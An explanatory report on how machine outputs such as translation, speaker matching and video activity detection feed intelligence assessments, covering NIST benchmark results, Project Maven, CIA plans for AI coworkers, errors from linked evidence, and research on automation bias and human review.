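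The main score is roughly an average miss rate. NIST averaged the share of real instances missed as the allowed amount of falsely flagged time rose from zero to 20 per cent of the time in which the activity was not happening. The 20 per cent limit is generous, since in twelve hours of video it allows up to about 2.4 hours of false alarms for a single activity. The best team, from the University of Central Florida, scored 0.365, where 0 is perfect. The table gives averages across the teams for activities like those in the invented case, with two others for comparison.

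| Activity | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Person rides bicycle | 0.252 |
| Vehicle stops | 0.434 |
| Person carries heavy object | 0.465 |
| Person transfers object | 0.552 |
| Person unloads vehicle | 0.613 |
| Person steals object | 0.836 |

The software detected a stopping vehicle more reliably than it detected people unloading one, and it did worst on activities such as theft, which may matter most to someone watching a building.

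In 2022 NIST used a measure that is easier to relate to an analyst's work. It set each system to produce one false alarm every ten minutes for each activity, and measured the share of real instances the system missed. *TRECVID22 Activity Detection in Extended Video Task Summary* (Fiscus, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for six teams and 20 activities. The best system missed 58 per cent of instances when it only had to identify when the activity happened, and 63 per cent when it also had to locate the people and objects in the frame. The next best missed 78 and 81 per cent. Vehicle activities were again easier to detect than those involving people.

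Suppose ten hand-overs took place during the twelve hours and the best system performed at its average level. It would find about four and raise 72 false alarms. At 15 seconds each, an analyst could check all 76 flags in 19 minutes and discard the false ones. She would still know nothing about the other six hand-overs. The check is a good use of her time for triage, but she couldn't use it to say how many hand-overs there were.

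These systems are several years old, and current ones probably miss less. In 2024 none of the three teams that entered matched the best result of 2022 on the same videos, but with so few entries, that reflects who took part more than the state of the technology. The 2022 and 2024 figures are also slightly less trustworthy than the 2020 ones, because teams ran the software on their own machines and only promised not to look at the videos.

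In some respects the tests were easier than an agency's work. According to NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* (2024), more than 100 actors performed the activities at a training centre in Indiana. Developers had a map and a 3D model of the site, over 160 hours of labelled video from it and a list of target activities. An agency filming an unfamiliar building has none of these. Fiscus and colleagues named unfamiliar sites, new camera views, infrared video and activities unknown in advance as problems for future tests.

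### Footage from the air

NIST's test used ground cameras, nearly all of them fixed. A drone's camera moves, pans and zooms, and may switch between ordinary and infrared video mid-recording. Pitstick and colleagues also list mostly grey images, shifting light and a view from above, in which a person may be only a small blob, as features of drone video. Zooming changes the whole picture even when nothing has happened on the ground, so software that detects change can flag the camera operator's actions as events.

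Sensors that watch a whole town from the air record only two or three frames a second, which makes fast movement and human behaviour hard to observe, according to Mobility Engineering's *Adding Context to Full-Motion Video for Improved Surveillance and Situational Awareness*. A three-second hand-over would span six to nine frames, but the half-second in which the package changes hands might appear in just one.

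SEI tested its system on FBI aerial video of protests in Baltimore, as a substitute for military footage. The software detected vehicles with a precision of 0.89, a measure that does not count the vehicles it missed. The best methods then available could not detect and track people who appeared so small, so SEI dropped the steps that track individual objects and applied the autoencoder to each whole frame.

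The system cut a 30-minute recording to 90 seconds. Pitstick and colleagues judged that the summary included at least some of the most important scenes, such as bright flashes that may have been fireworks, but they found it hard to work out the "plot" from it. Processing took about 70 minutes, more than twice as long as watching the video, though most of that time was spent extracting frames and dividing the recording into segments.

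They concluded that such summaries might help analysts to triage a large collection of videos, and that live video would need deeper analysis. This conclusion is fair, given that the result was modest even in 2018. Object detection has improved a great deal since then, but their request that software give its confidence, the main factors in its decision and a link back to the raw video is just as relevant to current systems. Without that link, an analyst could not easily check even a false detection.

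### Project Maven and the NGA in 2026

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to expand the use of software that detects, tags and tracks objects or people in images and video from aircraft and satellites. Its first task was to supply computer vision to the analysts who process such video, according to Pitstick and colleagues. From about 2022, the Pentagon divided the work between its Chief Digital and AI Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and makes maps, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

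The name Maven now covers two things. NGA Maven is a set of algorithms that find objects in imagery. In November 2023 the NGA made it a programme of record, a permanent programme with its own funding, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). The Maven Smart System is a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, drones and intelligence reports, and helps identify possible targets. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the US military was using it in every regional command by March 2026.

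On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the Smart System a programme of record too, and to move its administration and oversight from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office. He gave them until the end of September to complete the change. The order does not appear to affect NGA Maven, although Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about the project, told DefenseScoop she intended to check.

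The Smart System now does much more than help people watch drone video. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, users could identify a target, plan a course of action and act on it "all from one system". In September, he said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A former senior defence official called a shift from software that proposes targets for people to review to software from which the military directs attacks "a big deal". People have less time to go back to the footage when an attack follows soon after a detection.

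The NGA is also buying more commercial data and analysis, its deputy director said in the spring (Jamison, 2026, *NGA Widens Commercial Access to Satellite Data, AI Analytics*). In July it asked companies for AI that could detect changes to the landscape anywhere in the world, to keep its basic maps up to date (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). An analyst who receives an alert from a supplier needs to know the supplier's threshold for change, because changes below it will look the same to her as no change.

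Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the NGA, said that computer vision had helped analysts sort 40 per cent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. If the number of analysts and their hours stayed the same, they would have needed about 29 per cent less time for each image, a substantial saving for an agency short of analysts. But Whitworth led the organisation that runs the programme, and his figure measures how much analysts sorted, not how much they found or missed. They could sort 40 per cent more images simply by accepting the software's answers more quickly.

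The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NGA carried out an independent evaluation of how effectively the agency had integrated Maven, which they had announced in DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2024). They finished in February 2026 and made one recommendation. The entry for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026) lists it as still open. Both the report and the recommendation are secret, so outsiders cannot use them to test Whitworth's claim.

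## How separate machine outputs combine into one assessment

The analyst in the invented case now has a translated call, a proposed match to a known speaker and a summary of Thursday's video. The three outputs fit together well, because the call mentions a delivery on Thursday and the video shows boxes arriving that day. In the transcript, the second man also greets the caller by the known speaker's family name.

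Agreement between machine outputs is persuasive because each could be wrong in many ways, and unrelated errors are unlikely to produce one consistent story by chance. But outputs that share a cause can agree no matter how wrong they are. In *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, Skiadas (2025) argues that strategic surprise has often had less to do with missing information than with poor synthesis of what agencies already had. An analyst who combines machine outputs does this kind of synthesis, often without knowing which outputs influenced the others.

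### When likelihood ratios can be multiplied

In the illustrative archive, ten of 100,000 recordings contain the known man, so the odds that a given recording contains him start at 1 to 9,999. The voice match has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises the probability to about 9 per cent. Suppose his family name appears in 40 per cent of his calls and 2 per cent of other people's. The name then has a likelihood ratio of 20 (0.40 / 0.02), and multiplying the two ratios gives:

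odds = 1/9,999 × 1,000 × 20 ≈ 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of about 67 per cent. On the voice alone, the caller was probably someone else, but with the name added he is probably the known man.

This multiplication is safe only if the two items are independent given each hypothesis. Among the known man's calls, a high voice score must not make the name more or less likely to appear, and the same must be true among other people's calls. A dependence in one group could cancel out a dependence in the other, but an analyst should not count on it. Across the whole archive, the two items will still tend to occur together, because both are more common in the known man's calls, which is why they are evidence about him.

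If the items may be linked, the analyst needs the value of the name once she already has the match:

combined likelihood ratio = 1,000 × P(name | match, the known man is speaking) / P(name | match, someone else is speaking)

Suppose the transcription system received the speaker label before it transcribed the call. Engineers might design it this way because a list of likely names can help a recogniser with unfamiliar surnames. But the recogniser may then write the known man's name where the second man only mumbled a greeting. If it does this in every call with that label, the name will appear whoever is speaking, so the name has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays near 9 per cent.

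Suppose the voice search picks out all ten of the known man's recorded calls and 100 of other people's. The table shows how many of these 110 transcripts would contain the name in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | His calls with the name | Other people's calls with the name | Chance that such a call is his |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser never receives the label | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| The label makes it write the name every time | 10 | 100 | 9% |
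| The label makes it write the name in 30% of calls where nobody says it | 5.8 | 31.4 | 16% |
| It never receives the label, but a fifth of the false matches are relatives with the same family name | 4 | 9.6 | 29% |

Even occasional insertions of the name destroy most of its value as evidence, because the search returned so many more calls by other people than by the known man. The last row shows that the voice match and the name may not be independent even when transcription is perfect. A brother may sound like the known man and share his name, so a false voice match makes a misleading name more likely.

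The analyst could test the first link by playing the greeting. She may recognise a name even in a dialect she does not speak, though she is also more likely to hear a name she expects. If the second man clearly says the name, it is not a recogniser error, but this would not rule out a brother.

### Other hidden links

Two speaker identification systems from different suppliers may have been trained on the same public recordings, which include hardly any speakers of the man's dialect. Both may then mistake features of the dialect for features of his own voice, so agreement between them would do little to rule out that error.

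Metadata, such as a telephone number or the time of a call, can link outputs too. Suppose the agency collected the known man's speech by saving calls from his phone, but his brother made some of them. When the brother calls again from that phone, both the voice and the number will point to the known man. The analyst will seem to have two pieces of evidence, although one labelling mistake produced both.

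One recording can also reach the analyst twice. Two agencies may intercept the same call, or one may pass it to the other, and each may issue its own report. If she treats the reports as separate voice matches, she will multiply their likelihood ratios, 1,000 by 1,000, and conclude that the caller is the known man with 99 per cent probability. With only one recording, the probability is still about 9 per cent. Different translations can hide the duplication because the two reports will be worded differently.

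One output can also influence another through the agency's own files. If a report on a translated call led someone to label a building "the workshop" in a database, video summarisation software that uses the database may describe a van arriving "at the workshop". The video summary will then seem to confirm the translation when it has only repeated part of it. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the traditional intelligence cycle with a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at once and adapt to each other. This could make agencies much faster. It would also give an unchecked output more chances to influence the next one, so the agency would need to record what each tool had received.

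A less obvious risk comes from how the analyst chose the video. Suppose a van unloads boxes at this building on one day in ten, and the camera would record an arranged delivery nine times in ten. A van on Thursday would then have a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a delivery there. But suppose the agency had cameras on five buildings that could be "the workshop", each with the same daily chance of a van, and the analyst picked this one because a van came. The chance of an ordinary van at at least one of the five is about 41 per cent, compared with 93 per cent if someone had arranged a delivery to one of them, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.3. The analyst needs to know how many places somebody searched before finding footage that fitted the call.

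Even a sound figure of 67 per cent covers only the caller's identity. The conclusion also requires that the translation be accurate, that this building be the workshop and that the boxes be the delivery. Suppose these claims have probabilities of 80, 70 and 80 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The probability of the whole conclusion is then:

0.67 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.30

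On the British intelligence probability scale, the conclusion is "unlikely" even though every claim it depends on is at least "likely". Analysts can easily miss this when the story is coherent, because each added detail makes it feel more complete but is also another claim that could be wrong.

### How uncertainty disappears between stages

The analyst could do these calculations only if the tools reported their uncertainty, and they leave much of it out. In the earlier example, a translation model gave "workshop" a probability of 0.40 and "shop" 0.35, then printed only "workshop". Suppose evidence from another source later favours "shop" over "workshop" by two to one. An analyst who had both probabilities could work out that "shop" was now the better reading, with a relative weight of 0.70 to 0.40. If she has only the printed sentence, she may conclude that the new source contradicts the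 call.

The speaker match loses information in a similar way. The system produces a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and perhaps a list of other possible speakers, but someone enters only the top name in a database field called "speaker", which has no space for a number. The next reader can't tell from that field whether the system matched the voice or the caller gave his name. When a six-minute video summary of twelve hours of footage shows one van, a colleague may write "one vehicle visited" in a daily report. The analyst then reads a statement about all twelve hours that is based only on the six minutes in the summary.

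Each person who passes on a machine output may have a good reason to simplify it. A busy reader wants one translation, and a database is easier to search if it lists one speaker for each call. But each simplification removes a doubt that seems small to the person making it, and the all-source analyst cannot restore it.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* describes the same loss at the end of the process. The finished document usually omits the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the biases she weighed in her sources. The article proposes using AI to record each step, so that a searchable log of the analysis replaces the finished document as the end product. This is a good use of AI, since analysts do not have time to write everything down by hand. But the log would have to start with the first machine output. If it started when the analyst opened the file, it would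 record "workshop" and the known man's name as facts she was given.

### The CIA's plan for AI coworkers

Generative AI can now write the assessment as well as supply material for it. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described plans for AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the software would help draft key judgements (an assessment's main conclusions), compare drafts with tradecraft standards, help with triage and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis said the software would not do analysts' thinking for them and that people would stay in the process. Semafor reported that he expected the coworkers to be in all the agency's analytic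 platforms within two years. He said officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Ellis also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Published accounts differ on how much people contributed. Semafor reported that the AI wrote it without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico story, called it "fully autonomous". But SCSP's own account of the event, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called the report "AI-assisted". These descriptions may refer to different stages of the work, since software could have written every sentence after an officer had chosen the question and the material. Whether anyone checked the report against its sources before it went out matters more, but none of the accounts explains that.

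The type of report is also unclear. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs human sources. If so, it may have been a report of collected information rather than a finished assessment. The post is weak evidence, and no better source confirms the link to the Directorate.

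Later statements have added little about the report. In June John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said the agency would take "smart risks" with new technology and could not wait for a risk-free approach. He added that only people could decide which path to follow, according to the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). On 8 September Ellis said the agency was already giving officers advanced AI models, as MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports. Neither man gave error rates or described what an officer must check before approving a draft.

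A drafting tool would be useful even if it only improved prose and found missing qualifications. In the invented case, it could flag a draft that states no confidence level or treats an assumption as information. But if it receives only the English sentence, the speaker label and the video summary, it cannot detect that the name in the transcript came from the label. It may list the name and the speaker match as two reasons to believe the known man was calling. A draft can therefore meet a standard for explaining its evidence and still count the same evidence twice.

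### Pfaff's argument about framing

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argued in *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026 that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it takes part in the reasoning. Better sensors and faster computers mostly changed what analysts had to work with, she writes, and people still formed and debated the hypotheses. Generative AI can suggest hypotheses, summarise evidence and build a narrative, so it influences how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider well before they reach a conclusion.

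For example, suppose the analyst in the invented case asks a model to explain the call, the match and the van. The model might suggest that the known man was moving weapons, smuggling goods or running an ordinary business. She could compare these three hypotheses carefully and choose the best without noticing that they all assume he was the caller. Pfaff adds that the software can enter the reasoning repeatedly, so it may influence how a judgement develops as well as where it starts.

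She also warns that junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them how to judge evidence, and that software may pull analysts towards the most common interpretation. Reviewers will have to assess text partly written by a model, and an analyst under pressure may accept a draft uncritically because it sounds authoritative. By contrast, SCSP reports that CIA leaders expect AI to free officers from routine sifting, leaving more time for critical thinking and mentoring. Both could be right, depending on whether managers use the time saved for teaching or for more reports.

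Pfaff makes five recommendations:

1. Agencies should require analysts to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used.
2. They should reinforce human-centred methods, including dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques for testing alternatives.
3. They should combine several AI models with human judgement, so that analysts do not all converge on the same answer.
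4. They should train analysts to understand AI's limitations, such as hallucination, bias and overconfidence.
5. They should keep audit logs, validate outputs and review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

The first and fifth recommendations would directly help with the inserted name if they cover transcription and speaker labels as well as chatbots. An auditor could then see that the recogniser received the label before it wrote the transcript. The third recommendation needs some care because several models that read the same faulty transcript will probably repeat its mistake, though they may still disagree usefully about what the evidence means. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) also argues for AI literacy training. This could teach analysts to ask where the name came from, but they would need access to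 the processing record to find out.

Pfaff's note presents an argument without an experiment, so it does not measure how often AI changes the way analysts frame a problem, or whether their conclusions get worse when it does. Her supporting claim that AI cannot think is also weak. She notes that a language model, when asked, will answer that it cannot generate new knowledge, but a model's answer about itself is poor evidence of what it can do. Her concern about framing does not depend on this claim, since even a simple list of suggested hypotheses can influence what its reader considers.

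### AI as a source of alternatives

The same ability to suggest hypotheses could also widen an analyst's thinking. If she had not considered that a relative might be calling, a model's suggestion of it would lower her probability that the known man was calling from 67 to 29 per cent, on the illustrative figures. An analyst who works alone may frame a problem just as narrowly as a model would. Baxter's *Strengthening intelligence for the AI era* describes American investment in using a language model to find gaps in analysts' logic, which the model can do without writing the conclusion.

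Agencies may also lose a great deal by moving slowly. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the intelligence community could become obsolete without radical change. According to the foreword to CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a British research report, AI can help find new insights and give all-source analysts quick access to far more information. That could weaken Pfaff's worry about narrow framing, because an analyst might find a report that contradicts the model's first suggestion. However, neither Schlickenmaier's claim nor the foreword's measures whether assessments improve.

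*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines how the US Air Force could combine information from several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. It identifies opportunities for AI, including older expert systems that follow explicit rules. It advises the Air Force to prepare for skills to decline, and to choose tools that fit existing work because its staff are tired of new ones. It also recommends carefully built datasets with the right metadata. Such metadata would also help an analyst discover that two reports came from one recording. The report's systematic examination of risk used a notional AI system, so it cannot show how much a real one would improve or harm an assessment.

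The best evidence of gains comes from narrower tasks. In Martindale and Carpuat's triage experiment, a second neural translation more than doubled the odds of a correct relevance judgement. That is a good reason to use machine output to sort material, but it is little evidence of whether AI should draft key judgements. The sorting of comments about ISIS can be checked against correct answers, but an assessment may require an analyst to notice that everyone has asked the wrong question.

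An agency could test Pfaff's concern by giving analysts old cases with known outcomes and planting a few linked or false items in the evidence. Some analysts would work without generative AI, some would start from an AI draft, and some would write their own hypotheses before asking the AI for more. If those who started from a draft considered fewer hypotheses and missed more of the planted links, the result would support her concern. If those who asked for suggestions afterwards did best, the agency could have analysts write their own hypotheses first and then use the model to add others.

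## When human review catches machine errors and when it fails

Human review removes only the errors that the reviewer notices. A simple formula gives the number left:

errors remaining = items × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose that software translates 1,000 calls and makes a serious error in 80 of them. A language analyst who checks every translation against the recording and catches 60 per cent of the errors misses 32. An all-source analyst who reads only the English might catch 15 per cent, mostly those that make no sense in context, and miss 68. In both cases the agency could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every translation.

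A language analyst rarely has time to check 1,000 calls. If she checks 250 chosen at random, she will come across about 20 of the errors and catch 12, as many as the all-source analyst finds by reading all 1,000 translations. A second reader of the English would catch fewer than the ten further errors calculated from the formula (15 per cent of the remaining 68), because the errors the first reader missed are mostly those that read well, and they will read just as well to the second.

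### What changes the share caught

Access to the original probably matters most, because a fluent mistranslation may show no sign of error in the English. The reviewer also needs to understand the original well enough to check it, and someone who learned only the standard language may play a dialect call three times and still not hear the "not" that the recogniser dropped. Checking a four-minute call on a bad line properly can take half an hour, and a reviewer with forty calls to clear by evening will replay fewer of them.

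People also find it hard to keep looking for errors they seldom see. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when the software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a new translation model makes 40 serious errors instead of 80, but the language analyst relaxes and catches 30 per cent instead of 60. She misses 28 errors, compared with 32 before, so halving the model's errors reduces the number left after review by only an eighth. The new model is still worth having, since it would leave more errors than the old one only if she caught fewer than 20 per cent.

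The order in which the language analyst reads and listens may also matter. If she reads "workshop" in the transcript before she plays the recording, she may hear that word in an unclear sound. If she first writes down what she hears, any difference from the transcript shows her where to listen again. This takes longer, so an agency would have to reserve it for the passages that matter most.

### Automation bias and complacency

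Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking because the machine gave no alert. Accepting wrong output is an error of commission. In the invented case, the analyst would make this error if she named the known man as the caller despite a reliable report that he was in hospital that day. Failing to act because the machine gave no alert is an error of omission. She would make this error if she left the twelve hours of video unopened because the six-minute summary looked ordinary.

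Complacency is a failure to monitor the machine closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as when an analyst writes a report while software transcribes calls in the background. She is complacent if she never opens the recording, and shows automation bias if she opens it, hears a word that doesn't fit and accepts the transcript anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey thought attention was central to both problems, because people can look at contrary evidence without taking it in. They found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

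Analysts sometimes have good reason not to check machine transcripts. If 99 transcripts in 100 are right, an analyst who checks them all will spend most of her time confirming correct ones. But if she decides whether to check based only on how often transcripts are right, she may miss an error in one that matters a great deal.

Deferring to software can be fatal in military operations. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification software of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that established practice also favoured the automated settings. An operator who deferred to the software was therefore doing what the organisation expected. This problem differs from individual inattention and needs a different remedy.

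### Two experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how readily people change their minds on an algorithm's advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then did ten rounds in which part of each plane was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to respond. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

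People with the least familiarity with AI switched their answer 19 per cent of the time after seeing the algorithm's advice. The rate peaked at 29 per cent among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points. People who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent of those who had got none right.

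The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, so many had good reason to want help. A better sign of judgement is whether people switched from wrong answers to right ones. Among those with low practice scores, the share of algorithm-prompted switches that were improvements rose from about half at the lowest levels of AI background to nearly 70 per cent at the highest. But Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people their past experience of AI, so other differences between participants may explain part of the increase.

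Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Samotin, then repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, 236 cadets completed it, and the researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They concentrated on the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the survey group. The intervals around these estimates (4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3) do not overlap.

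Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They were all volunteers from one selective American institution, and 72 per cent were men. They also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become widely known. In the practice rounds they got 77 per cent right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the study cannot show that a course would make other people more like the cadets. It is therefore weak evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's doubts about training.

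In the same experiment, Kahn and colleagues report a much larger problem in the opposite direction, though their figures probably exaggerate it. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and call this algorithm aversion, meaning a reluctance to use an algorithm that would help. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and algorithmic advice in four of the nine conditions, about 1,560 trials would have included such advice, whether or not it matched the person's first answer. The published total is 1,592, so it appears to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. Since "following" advice meant switching to it, a cadet who answered correctly, saw the algorithm agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

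The same problem makes the estimates for wrong advice too low, because some participants had already made the algorithm's mistake and so could not switch to it. This probably affects the public more, as they made more mistakes of their own. The cadets' advantage is therefore probably real, but it remains unclear how often either group overrode a correct algorithm that contradicted them.

### When people and software do better together

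An agency that adds a human reviewer to a machine system usually assumes that the two will do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI and the two together performed. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

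| Comparison | Effect of combining (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Against the better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
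| Against the better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people considerably. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size (g) of 0.64 puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74 per cent of unassisted people. Yet on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was clearest when the AI was the better one, and in tasks where people chose between fixed options. For tasks in which people wrote or made something, the result is compatible with no gain.

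Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with three tasks from one earlier study. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Those who are bad at it sometimes overrule the AI when it is right.

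If this explanation is right, a language analyst who knows the dialect is like the people who identified birds. She can hear which apparent mistakes in the transcript are real, and may also learn from it where she misheard. An all-source analyst judging the same transcript is more like the people who read hotel reviews, and could make it worse by correcting it.

The averages need careful reading because results varied enormously between experiments, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined account for only some of the variation. They also excluded tasks that either people or AI could not do alone. An analyst who doesn't know a language cannot translate it alone, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether machine translation helps her, though it plainly can. It is more relevant to whether she should overrule the translation. The experiments end in mid-2023, so they include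 little on the language models agencies are now adopting.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did better. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but far too uncertain to show that this arrangement works.

### Confidence scores, explanations and answering first

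Designers often try to help reviewers by showing how confident the software is or why it reached its answer. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, neither kind of aid made a significant difference on average. Some displays may still help, since the average combines good ones with bad ones, but an agency should not assume that adding a confidence percentage to each line of a translation will.

A confidence score may be more useful for deciding which items to check than for deciding what to believe. Suppose the software marks 200 of the 1,000 translations as doubtful, and these contain 50 of the 80 errors. A language analyst who checks only those 200 and catches 60 per cent of their errors removes 30, compared with about ten if she checked 200 at random. But 50 errors remain, including all 30 in the translations the software was confident about, and those 30 may well be the ones that mislead.

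General claims that a system has been tested can also influence people. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the "tested" adviser in the experiment was wrong just as often as the other, although trusting a tested system more is sensible in ordinary life. A supplier's assurance could have the same effect on an analyst, even if nobody had tested the system on the dialect she works with.

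Written explanations can also mislead reviewers, as they sometimes did in Ki and colleagues' translation experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

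Part of the difficulty is that an explanation has to suit the person who receives it. In *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Analysis*, Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021) treat an explanation as an agreement between two parties about which features of a situation matter and why, and stress that agreement depends on what both parties know. They did the work for CREST, a British research centre on security threats that the UK intelligence agencies partly fund. In *Why Are You Telling Me That?*, Baber argues that an explanation should also cover why a decision was reached and what follows from it, as well as the algorithm and its data.

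A speaker identification system might accompany its match with a picture showing which moments of the call most affected the score. A speech scientist could learn something from the picture, but an all-source analyst might learn more from being told that both recordings came from the same telephone, that the line may have raised the score, and that the match justifies further listening but not naming anyone. CREST's *AI and System Developers* makes a similar point about saliency maps, which highlight what influenced a system's output. People find these maps intuitive, but their understanding of them may not correspond to how the system works.

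Researchers disagree about how much of a system's workings an analyst should see. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) propose that transparency is necessary for expert performance, while earlier researchers worried that it could burden people and leave them with less insight. Both could be right, depending on the display. A link from a translated line to four seconds of audio adds little to read and lets a language analyst check the line, whereas a page of model statistics may add a lot to read without helping the analyst check anything.

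Asking reviewers to answer before they see the machine's output has a clearer rationale than most displays, because their first judgement is then independent of the machine. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered first, so the rates of switching apply only to people who had already given an answer. Neither experiment included a group who saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much answering first protects people. It could also make people more likely to reject correct advice, if they defend an answer because they have given it.

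The method also requires a reviewer who can form her own answer. A language analyst can write down what she hears before opening the transcript. An all-source analyst can write down what she expects the caller to say, but that would be a guess, and it might only make her more suspicious of a translation that is accurate but unexpected.

### Rejecting correct output

The formula at the beginning assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct translation. If they sometimes do, it becomes:

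errors remaining = items × [error rate × (1 − share caught) + (1 − error rate) × share spoiled]

In the example, 920 of the 1,000 translations are correct. If the language analyst wrongly changes 5 per cent of those, she introduces 46 errors. Added to the 32 she missed, that makes 78, almost as many as the 80 she started with. At the same rate, the analyst reading only the English would finish with 114. Because that analyst catches only 12 errors, her review reduces the total only if she wrongly changes fewer than 1.3 per cent of the correct translations. The limit for the language analyst is about 5.2 per cent.

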